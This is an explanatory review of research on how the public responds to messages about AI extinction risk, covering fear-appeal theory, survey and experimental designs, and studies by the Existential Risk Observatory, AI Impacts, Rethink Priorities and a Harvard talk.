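# How the Public Responds to Messages About AI Risk

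## What counts as a response to an AI risk message, and how it is measured

An AI risk message is any article, video, speech, advertisement or conversation that warns people about harm from artificial intelligence. An extinction message warns that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. A present-harm message warns about harm that AI already causes or is close to causing, such as lost jobs, biased decisions or danger to children. Both kinds of warning predate current AI, but they became much more common after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Since then, university researchers, pollsters and campaign groups have studied how people with no background in the field react to such messages. They do not all measure the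 same thing, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between their results.

### Eight outcomes

Dana, an invented respondent, is a receptionist at a dental practice in Ohio. She watches a four-minute video in which a computer scientist warns that AI could end humanity and asks viewers to write to their senators.

| Outcome | What a researcher asks or records | Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | How likely is it that AI will wipe out humanity this century? | Goes from 5% to 15% |
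| Concern | How worried are you about AI? | "Somewhat", the same as before |
| Salience | What are the most important problems facing the country? | Rent, health insurance, schools |
| Policy support | Would you favour a law that requires safety tests? | Yes, as she would have said last week |
| Action | Does she sign, write, call or donate? | Does not write to anyone |
| Sharing | Would you pass this on? Does she? | Says no, then sends it to her brother to tease him |
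| Disengagement | Does she stop watching, or skip the next one? | Scrolls past the next two videos |
| Pushback | Does she dispute the message, the speaker or the request? | Tells a colleague that the man is selling a book |

Whether the video affected Dana depends on which response a researcher measures. Her belief changed, because her estimate tripled, but a researcher who counted only letters to senators would find no effect. Dana also supports safety tests, but she already did before watching, so her support is not evidence about the video's effect.

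Some of these outcomes are easy to confuse. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems a person thinks important, and someone can be very worried about AI and still rank other problems above it. Sharing intent is a stated willingness to pass something on, which in Dana's case was a poor guide to what she did. Campaigners care most about mobilisation, the step from concern to civic action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Disengagement means ignoring, avoiding or leaving a message without disputing it, whereas pushback means openly rejecting the message, its source or what it asks for. Both can leave a person's answer on a belief scale unchanged, even though the person who pushed back paid attention to the message.

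Academic surveys often break opinion into more parts. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) asked 1,330 US adults separate questions about their worries over particular outcomes, their support for further AI development and whether they thought the benefits outweighed the risks. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) had 1,110 members of the public rate short scenarios for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. One scenario was that AI considers humans a threat. A person can find that prospect dreadful but very unlikely, and a warning might change one judgement without changing the other.

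### Who is speaking

A trust cue is any feature of a message or its source that people use to judge whether to believe it. Researchers have paid most attention to the speaker's credibility, which Carl Hovland and his colleagues divided into expertise and trustworthiness in the 1950s. Expertise is how far the audience believes the speaker is a source of correct claims. Trustworthiness is how confident the audience is that the speaker is saying what he or she thinks is true. *The Effect of Top-Level Domains and Advertisements on Health Web Site Credibility* describes trustworthiness as a judgement about motive, and gives commercial gain as an example of a motive that makes a source less trustworthy. Expertise and trustworthiness can differ sharply when the subject is AI. For example, the head of an AI company who warns about its product knows the subject well but also has a reason to advertise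 how powerful the product is.

Researchers usually express the size of such effects as *d*, the difference between the average answers of two groups divided by the spread of those answers. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* summarises a meta-analysis by Kumkale and colleagues, which put the effect of a credible source on attitudes at 0.35 to 0.42, depending on the statistical method, when attitudes were measured straight after the message. The effect varied with people's prior knowledge, the strength of their existing attitudes and how long after the message they were asked.

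Experts' advantage looks smaller on social media. *The effect of source expertise on the persuasiveness and sharing of health information* (Simmonds, Ransom and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16 effects from ten papers and found that experts were more persuasive than ordinary users by 0.20 (on a measure close to *d*), with the lower end of the margin of error close to zero. Results varied widely between studies. In one TikTok experiment, viewers rated a speaker who identified as a clinical psychologist as less credible than a casually dressed speaker in a bedroom. Expertise made no consistent difference to sharing. Of 17 comparisons, seven favoured experts, four favoured non-experts and six showed no difference. These studies all concern health claims, where a patient's own experience has some value. Nobody has personal experience of extinction, so expertise may matter more in warnings about it,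 but this is a guess.

### Threat and efficacy

A warning about extinction is bound to frighten people who believe it, and researchers have long studied the effects of frightening messages. The best-known theory in this field is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte introduced in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992) and applied to public hazards in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995).

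In the model, a person who receives a warning makes two judgements. The first is how bad the threat would be and whether it could happen to them. If they decide that it wouldn't be very bad or couldn't happen to them, they don't go on to the second. Witte's example is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 US health authorities announced that 80 million households should test for it. The tests were simple and inexpensive, but the public barely responded, because people underestimated the danger and assumed their own homes had less of the gas than average.

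People who do feel threatened then make a second judgement, about efficacy, which is whether something can be done about the threat and whether they can help do it. If efficacy seems high, they try to control the danger, for instance by wearing sunscreen to prevent skin cancer. If it seems low, they control their fear instead, by putting the subject out of mind, denying the danger or deciding that the speaker is being manipulative. People switch from controlling the danger to controlling their fear when perceived threat exceeds perceived efficacy, which Witte calls the critical point. When people feel only moderately able to cope, a more alarming message therefore helps until they reach that point, after which they give up trying to control the danger.

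An extinction message combines an enormous threat with no obvious remedy for the listener. Witte classed nuclear reactor accidents, radioactive waste and DNA technology as high in threat and low in efficacy, and extinction from AI would seem to belong with them. She also cites a poll conducted near two French nuclear power stations after the Chernobyl accident. Only 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what measures would protect them if one happened.

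The model fits AI imperfectly, though. Most of the research behind it concerns people who can protect themselves, for example by using sunscreen. Listeners have no comparable protection against AI. Their options are mostly political and work only if many other people act too. Witte lists angry protest by people living near a reactor as a way of controlling fear. But a group that campaigns on AI may want angry protest, so a study that used her categories unchanged would count some successful mobilisation as rejection of the message.

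Two meta-analyses have tested the model. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found the greatest behaviour change where strong fear came with high efficacy, and the most defensive responses where strong fear came with low efficacy. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 articles with 27,372 participants and found an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined. The effect was 0.43 for messages with a statement about efficacy and 0.21 for those without one. If answers follow a bell curve, about 67% of people who saw a message with an efficacy statement would score above the average person in the comparison group, against 58% of those who saw a message without one.

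Efficacy statements roughly double the effect of frightening messages, but messages without them still work on average. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which frightening messages backfired. This is hard to reconcile with the simpler versions of the theory that practitioners share. For example, ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)* warns that a fear appeal can backfire if it leaves out how to reduce the risk. However, the average effect can rise even if part of the audience shuts the message out, and participants in an experiment usually sit through a message that they could have closed at home.

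Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that messages depicting a great deal of fear did no better than messages depicting a moderate amount (a difference of −0.05, from only 21 samples). Appeals for a single action did better than appeals for a repeated one, 0.43 against 0.21, which is mildly encouraging for AI campaigns that ask people to do one thing, such as sign a petition. But 202 of the 248 samples dealt with health, and only 13 dealt with the environment or society. Those 13 averaged 0.24, with a margin of error that extended almost to zero.

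### Avoidance, reactance and two-sided messages

*Appeal to fear in health care* summarises three ways of rejecting a frightening message that Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach identified in 1953: people stop paying attention, they turn on the communicator, or they defend themselves by forgetting the message, losing interest in it or playing down the threat. Turning on the communicator is pushback, while the other two are mostly disengagement.

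Information avoidance is a form of disengagement that can begin before the message arrives. In a 2010 review, Kate Sweeny and her colleagues defined it as behaviour intended to prevent or delay learning information that is available but may be unwelcome. The standard example is a patient who does not collect a test result. Some people may avoid news about AI precisely because they think the warnings are right. Avoidance is hard to study because people who avoid a subject are less likely to agree to a survey about it.

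Reactance is resistance that arises when people feel a message is pressing or manipulating them. Jack Brehm proposed the idea in 1966. He argued that people who sense a threat to their freedom to decide try to win it back, often by doing the opposite of what the speaker wants. Pressure triggers reactance more than fear does, so a listener may accept every factual claim in a warning and still resent being told "you must act now". Witte treats reactance as one way people control fear, but a message can provoke it without frightening anyone.

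Speakers sometimes try to avoid this reaction with a two-sided message, which includes counterarguments as well as the speaker's own case. A two-sided message about extinction might say that many AI researchers think the danger is remote, then explain why the speaker disagrees. Daniel O'Keefe found in a 1999 meta-analysis that two-sided messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones when they answered the objections, but less persuasive when they only mentioned them.

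### How the studies work

The cheapest design is the pre/post study, in which researchers ask people some questions, show them a message and ask the same questions again, often with no comparison group. Suppose 30% of an audience think extinction plausible before a talk and 45% think so afterwards. The talk may have changed their minds, but the figure could also have risen because some people who disliked the talk left before the second questionnaire, or because those who stayed gave the answers they thought the organisers wanted.

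That last problem is a demand effect, a change in answers that arises because respondents guess what the researcher wants. Martin Orne argued in 1962 that people in experiments try to be good subjects and help the study along. They can do this without lying. A respondent who is torn between "somewhat" and "very" worried just after watching a video about the end of the world may pick the answer that seems expected.

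A randomised experiment assigns people by chance to different messages, or to none, so that researchers can attribute differences between the groups to the message. In *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?*, for example, participants read an article about COVID-19 and then reported whether they intended to follow protective measures. The researchers varied how threatening the article was and how much it did to boost efficacy, so they could test whether threat works better when combined with efficacy, as Witte's model predicts.

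Random assignment does not remove demand effects. People who have read a warning about AI can guess the purpose of the next question, but people who have read about gardening cannot, and this may explain some of the difference between the groups. Comparing two warnings is safer because both groups feel similar pressure to answer a certain way. Asking again weeks later also helps, as does recording an action that takes the respondent's time or money. Other formats, in which people pick the best and worst of several messages or turn a dial as they watch, compare messages with each other but do not show whether any of them changed people's minds.

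Even honest answers in a good experiment may be a poor guide to behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found no difference in how many people got a tetanus vaccine. In the fear-appeal data of Tannenbaum and colleagues, fear rose by 1.00 in the 71 samples that measured it, more than three times the average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Extinction messages rely heavily on severity, and in the same data, messages that stressed only how severe a threat was, without stressing that it could affect the reader, changed attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was not clearly different from zero.

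The gap may well be wider for AI than for vaccines. Answering a survey takes little effort, whereas writing to a senator takes an evening, and respondents may hear a week of other news before they get to it. Few people have an occasion, like a doctor's appointment for vaccines, when someone asks them to act on their beliefs about AI.

### Who does the research

University researchers mostly want to explain opinion. Palm and colleagues hoped to inform policy on whether to regulate AI or encourage it, and Brauner and colleagues wanted AI development to take account of what the public values. Few of these researchers need a particular message to be the most persuasive. Polling firms want figures that represent a whole population and that a client or newspaper can use, so they tend to ask short questions and often show no message.

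Advocacy groups ran or funded several of the studies in this field. They want to know which words will make people more concerned or more willing to act, and they often test things that academics neglect, such as whether people will actually sign something. The numbers can still be right, but the groups' interest affects which messages they test and which results they publish. A group that tests twenty messages and reports only the best one will probably overstate how well that message works, even if it conducted every interview properly, because the top score out of twenty is usually partly luck.

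## How far one article, video, argument or talk moves people's beliefs

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group founded in the Netherlands, wants more people to know about threats to human survival. In December 2022 it began testing whether news coverage of AI could raise that awareness. Two later studies, one of short written arguments and one of a public talk, also asked people to estimate the risk before and after a message. The average estimate rose in all three studies, by one to seven percentage points, but none of the designs can show that the message caused the whole rise.

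### News items and videos

Alexia Georgiadis wrote the Observatory's study, and the group's director, Otto Barten (2023), summarized its results in *Paper Summary*. The 500 participants were American and Dutch adults recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. In each of ten surveys, 50 people read or watched one item. Seven of the items were articles, including a 500-word explainer from Vox, an opinion piece from the Washington Post and three pieces from Dutch newspapers. The other three were videos: a CNN segment on Stephen Hawking's warnings, a video of Elon Musk's warnings and one by the YouTuber PewDiePie.

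Before and after the item, participants listed and ranked the events they thought could cause human extinction in the next century. They also estimated the probability that AI would do so, and the average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The Observatory counted participants as more aware if they added AI to their list or moved it up. By that measure, an average of 40% became more aware, ranging from 26% for the least effective item to 64% for the most effective.

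Videos moved people's beliefs 4.8 percentage points more than articles did. This gap is hard to interpret because only three items were videos and none of those was in Dutch, so differences between the two countries could account for some of it. Participants generally trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels. Women moved 4.3 points more than men, and people with a bachelor's degree moved 3.0 points more than those with other levels of education.

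Even a single item's success can have several explanations. Readers of the summary noticed that the CNN segment had done especially well, and one, Geoffrey Miller, suggested that Hawking's reputation was the reason. Jakub Kraus replied that most of the segment was an interview with the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, and that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had not done especially well.

Vasco Grilo objected to the way the Observatory scored changes. On the probability question, it counted any increase as an effect and any decrease as "no effect", the same as an unchanged answer. A change from 20% to 21% therefore counted as an effect, while a drop from 50% to 5% did not. If 30 of 50 participants gave a different answer the second time only because they couldn't remember the first, and 15 went up and 15 went down, this scoring would show raised awareness in 30% of participants even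 if the average stayed the same.

Barten answered that the full paper also reports average changes. The rise from 13.5% to 20.3% is one of these, so it includes people whose estimates fell. The objection is also weaker against the figures of 26% to 64%, which come from the lists. Only about 7% of participants named AI before they saw anything, so very few could have dropped it or moved it down.

### The follow-up study

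The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise in April 2023, when ChatGPT had been in the news for several months. It showed seven items to 350 Americans, again with 50 people per item. It added a question about concern, on a scale from 0 to 10, and asked people whether they trusted the outlet.

| Item | Trusted the outlet | Added AI or moved it up | Rise in average estimate | Rise in concern |
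|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, article | Over 80% | 52% | About 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell | Over 80% | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus | Over 80% | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| Time, Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 80% | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Time, Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | Over 80% | Between 30% and 48% | About 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News, article | 55% | About 30% | About 4 points | 0.9 |
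| Fox News, video | 62% | About 30% | About 8 points | 0.7 |

The Observatory concluded that items from trusted outlets have more effect. The concern scores fit this conclusion best. But the Fox News video raised the average estimate about as much as the Economist article did, and Barten's own article, in a magazine that most participants trusted, was one of the two weakest items on that measure. The items also differed in much more than their outlets. For instance, the Fox News video reported how the White House had responded to concerns about AI, whereas Yudkowsky's article called for shutting down AI development.

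Samples of 50 are also too small to rank the items. If all seven had been equally good at getting people to name AI, chance alone would typically have produced a gap of about 19 points between the best and the worst, and the actual gap was 22. In the first study, chance would typically have produced a gap of about 21 points between the best and worst of the ten items. The actual gap was 38, so some of those items probably worked better than others. The Observatory also found that longer articles tended to raise awareness more often, though the Washington Post piece did much worse than a Salon article of similar length.

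Support for policies rose with belief. In the Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*, the share of participants who wanted AI laboratories to pause for six months rose from 24% to 39%. The share who wanted the government to impose a pause if the laboratories did not do so rose from 22% to 35%. Support for a laboratory pause was highest, at 54%, after the CNN and CNBC items, which both argued for one.

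Peter Wildeford cautioned that people on Prolific are more liberal and better educated than Americans overall, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The Observatory replied that its samples were large enough to detect changes of this size. A large sample makes it less likely that the changes are due to chance, but it doesn't address Wildeford's concern, because a larger sample from Prolific would be skewed in the same way.

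### What a control group would change

Neither of these studies had a control group, so the items may not have caused the whole rise. In the Observatory's first study, every participant estimated the chance of extinction from AI before seeing the item. That question alone could have led people to think of AI when they listed causes of extinction again.

Suppose the Observatory had asked another group the same questions but given them an article about bridge repairs. If this group's average estimate had stayed at 13.5%, the AI items would account for the whole 6.8-point rise. If it had risen to 16%, the AI items would account for 4.3 points, and answering the questions twice would account for the other 2.5. If 15% of the bridge readers had added AI to their lists or moved it up, the AI items would have raised awareness by 25 points instead of 40.

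*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, by Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, describes an experiment that randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about AI risk. One article was frightening, one was hopeful and one moved from fear to hope. Among readers of the frightening article, 9% gave the risk the highest score on a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Readers of this article were also a third as likely as the control group to give the lowest score. The frightening article raised people's sense of risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one.

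All three articles also increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three could be due to chance. Johanna attributes the hopeful article's strength partly to readers' belief that regulation would work, which is close to what Witte means by efficacy. The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause the most.

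This is better evidence than the Observatory's that a warning itself changes beliefs. But a student did the study in one summer, and she says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and asks readers to treat the results with some caution. The study also used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of the articles may have produced the differences.

### Short written arguments

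Katja Grace and Nathan Young of the research group AI Impacts had collected arguments that AI threatens humanity, and wanted to know whether the ones they found weak would also fail to convince the public. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) reports the results of their polling, which Grace calls "small and scrappy". They ran four polls with about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the largest.

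Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again. The poll introduced all eleven as arguments that AI might threaten humanity, but one was a dummy that argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

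In the first poll, people lowered their estimates far more often than they raised them, and many of them said they found the argument fairly compelling. Grace and Young eventually attributed this to the counterarguments printed under each argument. Among people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. If people had been equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 80.

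*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* contains the arguments and some of the counterarguments. One argument is that people who agree about what is good today might, with much more power, choose outcomes that others would find catastrophic, and that AI could give some of them that power. The counterarguments, which are left unanswered, are that human values may turn out to be similar and that the same argument would apply to anything that gives people more power.

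When the arguments were presented without counterarguments, the average estimate in the main poll rose by about 1.3 points, a small change in the intended direction. Of the 500 people polled, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large between the first two groups about one time in 15, so this is weak evidence that the arguments changed people's estimates on balance.

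The dummy argument, a paragraph about music, makes the result even harder to interpret. It was third worst of the eleven at raising estimates, ahead of two genuine arguments, but third best on the compelling scale. A commenter on the post pointed out that it is quite a good argument that AI will make music, and people may have been rating it on that basis.

Grace was surprised that the argument from expert opinion came last, because campaigners use it so often. The wording may explain this. Participants read that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction, but their own estimates had averaged 24% before they read anything. Someone who starts at 24% and reads that experts think 5% has a good reason to lower their estimate, though the same sentence might alarm someone who starts at 1%.

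Arguments about people misusing power or technology, or about events moving too fast to control, raised estimates the most. Arguments about AI as a rival species or a new kind of agent were less effective. But only about 45 people read each argument, so the order could easily change if the poll were repeated.

#### How the answer format changed the estimates

Some participants typed a number, some moved a slider and some chose from buttons showing ranges. People with buttons gave substantially lower estimates before reading any argument. Young's explanation is that having separate buttons for less than 1% and for 1% to 5% made low answers look more acceptable.

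The format also affected how often people changed their answers. People using a slider changed theirs most often, both up and down, presumably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. People who chose a range with a button changed their answers about as often as people who typed a number. This puzzled Grace, because a range such as 5% to 25% should hide small changes. Some of the changes were probably noise. For example, one participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, then lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%.

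These differences make it risky to compare levels between studies. The Observatory's participants started at 13.5% and those of AI Impacts at 24%, but the gap doesn't show that the public had become more worried by 2024. The median in the AI Impacts polls was only 11%, so a minority with very high estimates pulled the average up. The Observatory also asked about extinction within a century, while AI Impacts set no date and included the loss of power.

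### A talk at Harvard

An hour-long event exposes people to much more argument than a paragraph on a screen does. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that companies should not build superhuman AI. He spoke for about 13 minutes, talked for about 35 with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), a study Soares co-wrote of his own event, reports what the audience thought before and after.

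Attendees used their phones to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89 who completed both surveys.

The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%, using the midpoint of each range. The mean, calculated from the same midpoints, rose only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer the second time, and 6 gave a lower one.

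The median rose so much more because it can only jump from one range to the next. If five attendees gave answers with midpoints of 30%, 50%, 50%, 70% and 70%, the median, or middle answer, would be 50% and the mean 54%. If one of those who chose 50% then moved up one range, the median would rise to 70% but the mean only to 58%. The mean is the better guide to how far this audience moved, although it is also approximate because nobody knows where in a range each person's true estimate lay.

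People who knew less about the subject moved more.

| Had heard or read about the subject | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The four groups had started with similar estimates, so newcomers were not simply catching up with people who already thought the risk was high. The fall among experts comes from two people out of ten and could easily be chance, though it fits an earlier result. People who already know the arguments have less to learn from hearing them again, and in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts who read material on AI safety became slightly more concerned, but the change was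 too small to show that the reading had any effect.

However, the survey asked about familiarity only after the event. People shaken by the talk might well have concluded that they had known little beforehand, which would strengthen the pattern in the table. Newcomers may also be more likely to give the answer a speaker seems to want.

The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and its median estimate before the talk was about 50%. Kestin and Soares compare this with a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median was 5% on a similar question that didn't tell them to assume companies would be unimpeded. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the matched attendees already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. Afterwards 96% did, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. A general audience's beliefs would have more room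 to change, but that audience might also be less willing to change them.

Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If the talk didn't change their views, the average rise among everyone who took the first survey would be about 4.4 points. If some of them left because they were annoyed, the average rise could be lower.

Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience was self-selected and faced social pressure to report a higher estimate after such a talk. They are less cautious in interpreting the audience's confidence in its estimates, which rose on average from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. People who had heard only a little about the subject gained the most confidence. People who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign of real belief change. This is probably evidence that people weren't answering at random, but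 an hour with a fluent speaker could make newcomers more confident whether or not his argument was sound.

### Answered and unanswered counterarguments

Kestin had collected objections from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety, and he put them to Soares on stage. One was that language models may be better able than earlier kinds of AI to understand what people want, because they learn from human writing. The audience's estimates went up after a talk in which Soares could reply to each objection, whereas estimates went down in the AI Impacts polls, where participants saw objections that nobody answered.

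The AI Impacts result fits O'Keefe's finding that raising objections helps a speaker only if the speaker answers them. It is an especially clear case because the objections appear to have reversed the effect.

In a debate, the audience also hears from people who disagree with the message. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* describes a debate held in Toronto in June 2023. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. The share of the audience that agreed with Bengio and Tegmark was 67% before the debate and 64% after it, although 92% had said beforehand that they might change their minds.

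That small fall may mean nothing, because the voting system failed at the end and the organisers collected the final vote by email. It is unclear how many people replied. In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, Karl von Wendt suggests that the two may have done no better because Mitchell's points, such as that people have always been afraid of new technology, were familiar to everyone, while the case for extinction risk was new and harder to follow. He describes himself as heavily biased in favour of Bengio and Tegmark.

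These cases differ in more than whether objections were answered. The Harvard audience listened for an hour to an author it had come to hear, whereas the AI Impacts participants read a few unattributed lines. The objections in the polls were also the last thing people read before they gave their second estimate. Even within the AI Impacts polls, the comparison is between different rounds, because Grace and Young removed the counterarguments from some polls instead of randomly assigning who saw them. A commenter suggested printing a reply under each counterargument, which would test the effect of answering objections directly and cheaply.

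For campaigners, the safest reading is that raising an objection without answering it is likely to reduce support. None of these studies compared answering an objection with leaving it out, so it isn't known which works better for AI risk. Persuasion aside, there is a reason to include counterarguments: if a short objection is enough to lower people's estimates, the estimates they give after a one-sided message may not last beyond their first conversation with a sceptic.

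### How long the effects last

None of the three studies followed up with participants. The Observatory noted in its first summary that, in earlier research, about half of such effects tended to persist. After its second summary, it called for longer studies of AI risk messages.

The best evidence on newspaper articles comes from *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* by Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018). They randomly assigned people to read one of five opinion pieces or none, and the pieces shifted views on the policy in question by 10 to 20 percentage points. The difference between readers and non-readers shrank by about half within ten days (World Economic Forum, 2018), but changed little between then and day 30.

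*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to a chatbot about British politics remained one month later.

If beliefs about extinction faded at the same rates, the Observatory's rise of 6.8 points would shrink to about three points after a month. They may fade more slowly, because people hear about taxes and immigration all the time and have settled views to return to, while many of the Observatory's participants may have been hearing the case for extinction risk for the first time. Or they may fade faster, because an estimate that someone first thought about five minutes ago may be easy to forget.

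Later news also makes lasting effects hard to detect. The Existential Risk Observatory has kept asking new groups of Americans to list possible causes of extinction, without showing them anything first. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share who named AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% after the summer of 2026. The group calls this a rough measure and admits that some participants don't take the questions seriously. Anyone who read one of its articles in 2022 has since lived through nearly four years of news about AI. To measure that article's effect, researchers would have needed a control group that lived through the same news.

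## Why some Americans rejected the one-sentence statement on extinction

Nearly everyone in Soares's Harvard audience agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction before he spoke. Most of the American public also agreed when a think tank asked them in 2023, but about a quarter disagreed. A follow-up study asked people who disagreed to write down why. Their answers are one of the few detailed records of how members of the public argue against an extinction message.

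The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the statement on 30 May 2023. The signatories wanted "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to become a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". When the Australian university ACU reported on the statement, more than 300 AI experts had signed it, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field. Michael Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

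Days later, on 2 and 3 June, Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises charities and funders, polled 2,407 US adults through Prolific. It adjusted the results to match the adult population by age, education, party and other characteristics. Jamie Elsey and David Moss reported them in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (2023). They estimated that 59% of adults agreed with the statement, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. On a question about support rather than agreement, 58% supported the statement, 22% opposed it and 18% were neutral. Opposition may have been slightly lower than disagreement because some people disputed the claim but had nothing against its aim.

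Few of those who agreed can have been very alarmed, since 68% of adults worried about AI in their daily lives "only a little bit" or not at all. When asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, people most often said about 1%. The median was 15%, and a minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up to 26%. Only 13% put the chance at exactly zero. Twice as many disagreed with the statement, so at least half of those who disagreed must have thought extinction was possible.

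### The written reasons

For Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Moss and his colleagues showed the statement to another 1,101 Americans on Prolific and asked them to explain their answers briefly. Lance Bush sorted the comments of the 342 people who disagreed into themes, and Moss reviewed his work and coded the comments a second time. One comment could contain several themes, but the person had to state each one explicitly. For example, "AI is nothing to worry about" would not count as a denial that AI could cause extinction.

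| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | A typical comment, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36% | War and pandemics matter more to ordinary people |
| Not extinction | 23.4% | The risk of extinction is overblown |
| Not yet | 21.6% | AI may be dangerous one day, but not now |
| Control | 8.8% | AI does only what people program it to do |
| Benefits | 8.8% | We should embrace AI |
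| Not capable | 5.0% | AI has no feelings, so it has no reason to take over |
| Science fiction | 2.9% | These people have seen too many films |
| Not physical | 0.6% | AI has no body to attack us with |

These percentages cover only a minority of the people surveyed. The 36% who mentioned other priorities were about 11% of everyone in the survey, and the 2.9% who mentioned science fiction were ten people. One reader of the study took the second row to mean that only 23% of the public disbelieved in extinction from AI. Moss replied that other people might also disbelieve in it without giving that as their reason, and that some of them might even agree with the statement. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* gives 7.9% for "not yet", but that is the share who mentioned both "not yet" and other priorities.

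The sample was young, with a median age of 30, and Rethink Priorities did not weight it to match the population. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about five points either way on the 36%.

### The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war

The most common objection was that the statement gave AI too much importance. Many people compared AI with the two other threats the statement named, as in the comment "It's not nuclear war bad". Another person wasn't keen on AI but thought it unfair to put it on the same scale as major world crises. People who objected for this reason may still want governments to reduce the risk.

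Part of the trouble is the word "alongside", which readers could take to mean that AI is as important as nuclear war, that the two are roughly the same kind of problem, or only that AI belongs on the same list. Suppose a man thinks AI is the world's tenth most serious problem and wants a new agency to deal with it. He would reject the statement if he took "alongside" to mean "as important as", but accept it if he took it to mean "on the same list as". He could agree with a call for action on AI that didn't mention nuclear war, without changing any of his beliefs.

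However, because that rewording removes the comparison, more people might agree with the statement because they misunderstood it. Rethink Priorities points out that the comparison makes clear that the signatories are talking about a catastrophe and not about lost jobs.

Many people also brought up threats that the statement left out, especially climate change. When readers discussed Rethink Priorities' findings online, one argued that this omission was probably the statement's biggest problem because it made the statement sound somewhat right-wing. Another guessed that mentioning climate change would also lose support, from people on the right who dislike the subject and people on the left who would feel that the comparison belittled it. Nobody in the discussion had data on which effect would be larger.

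Some experts shared the public's priorities. In RMIT's *Claiming AI can lead to human extinction is an overreaction*, Matthew Warren, a professor of cyber security, called the statement hype that takes away from real challenges such as global warming and famine. His claim that the statement distracts from these challenges needs separate evidence.

Among people who disagreed with the statement, 43.3% of the younger half said other priorities were more important, compared with 27.8% of the older half. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 370. Concern about climate change could explain the gap and may also help explain why adults aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree in the first poll, although a majority of them still agreed.

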